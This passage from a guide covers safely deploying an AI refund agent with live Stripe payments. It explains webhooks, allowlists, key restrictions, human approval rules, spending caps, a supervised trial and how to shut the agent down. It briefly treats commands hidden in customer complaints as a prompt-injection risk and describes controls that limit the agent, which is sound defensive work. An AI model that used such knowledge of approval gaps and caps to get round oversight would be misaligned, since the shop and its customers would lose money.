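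Live mode also needs its own webhook endpoint. If the shop forgets to register one, the agent will still issue refunds, but the shop won't receive the message when a refund fails. Stripe advises checking that the live endpoint can handle messages that arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. The shop should also set both environments to the same version of Stripe's API, because the version determines the format of those messages.

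#### The allowed destinations

In production, the harness needs the real order database and a mail server that reaches customers. If the shop takes PayPal, the PayPal hostname also changes. The shop should compare the test and production allowlists line by line and be able to explain every addition. It should also run the sealing script again, because the production sandbox is a separate machine with its own settings.

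The access policy needs to include the production server's address, or Stripe will block every refund. It also needs to exclude the test machine's address, or a live key that ends up on that machine by mistake will still work. The shop can check both with a live key that can only read its product list. The key should work from the production server and fail from the test machine.

### Limits on a live agent

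The compute sandbox stays in place after release, but the refunds are now real, so other safeguards have to limit them. A restricted key can prevent payouts, but its permissions don't limit refund amounts, so a key that can refund $40 can also refund $4,000.

Stripe's approval rules can depend on the amount, who made the request, or how many requests arrive within a certain period. A rule can either hold the request for a person to approve or block it. Other payment companies have similar controls. *Configure account rules*, from Checkout.com's documentation, gives the example of holding refunds above a chosen amount for approval.

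The shop should begin with Stripe's default, which holds every refund requested with an agent's key. Meta's "Rule of Two" guideline, which LangChain cites, supports this. Under it, an agent shouldn't act on its own if it reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can change things or communicate externally. The refund agent meets all three conditions, so it needs human approval or another reliable check before it issues a refund.

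A shop with 1,000 complaints a month would have to approve about 33 refunds a day, and tired reviewers may stop reading them. Once the agent has a good record, the shop could require approval only for refunds above $100. For smaller ones, the refund tool would check that the delivery record shows a missing item, that the price matches the order, and that nobody has already refunded the item. Because these checks run in ordinary software, a command hidden in a complaint can't override them. The shop should add the checks before the sandbox test so that the same seeded orders test them too.

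A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $100, and also after ten refunds in an hour, the agent can still pay out $1,000 an hour without review. Stripe applies only one active rule to an action, so the shop can't add a second rule that blocks very large refunds. The simplest solution is a daily spending cap in the refund tool. At $40 each, 33 refunds a day come to about $1,300, so a cap of $2,000 would leave room for a busy day.

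Approval creates another risk, because Stripe carries out an approved request automatically, possibly days after the agent made it. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund on Monday, and an employee refunds the same lamp on Tuesday after the customer calls. If a reviewer approves the waiting request on Wednesday, Stripe will pay another $40, since the two refunds together are still within the original $80. Reviewers should therefore check the payment's current state as well as the agent's request.

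### A small live trial

Some things happen too slowly for the sandbox to reproduce. A customer sees her refund about 5 to 10 business days after the shop issues it, according to Stripe. Cardholders typically have 120 days to dispute a payment, and a dispute can last two or three months. A customer who has waited a week may write again, angry, and the agent has to recognise that her money is on its way. The shop can seed the test data with that situation, but it can't predict everything people will write while they wait.

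The trial has to use genuine complaints. Stripe bans live-mode tests with real payment details, so staff can't buy lamps with their own cards and ask the agent for refunds. The shop could give the agent its next 100 missing-item complaints and have a person approve each refund. The reviewer should note every request that needed a correction, including those with the right amount but a misleading message to the customer.

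Even if the agent handles a hundred complaints without an error, its failure rate could still be about 3%, so the shop should relax its limits gradually. Because a failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back, the shop should also wait that long after the last refund before counting them all as successful, and keep watching for disputes after that.

Before the trial begins, the shop should decide what would end it, such as a refund to the wrong customer or an outside connection that nobody can explain. The quickest way to stop the refunds is to expire the agent's key in Stripe. Rotating the key with a grace period could leave the old one working for up to seven days. Staff should also deny any of the agent's requests still waiting for approval. If the agent has its own key, as Stripe recommends for each service, customers can still buy lamps after it expires.
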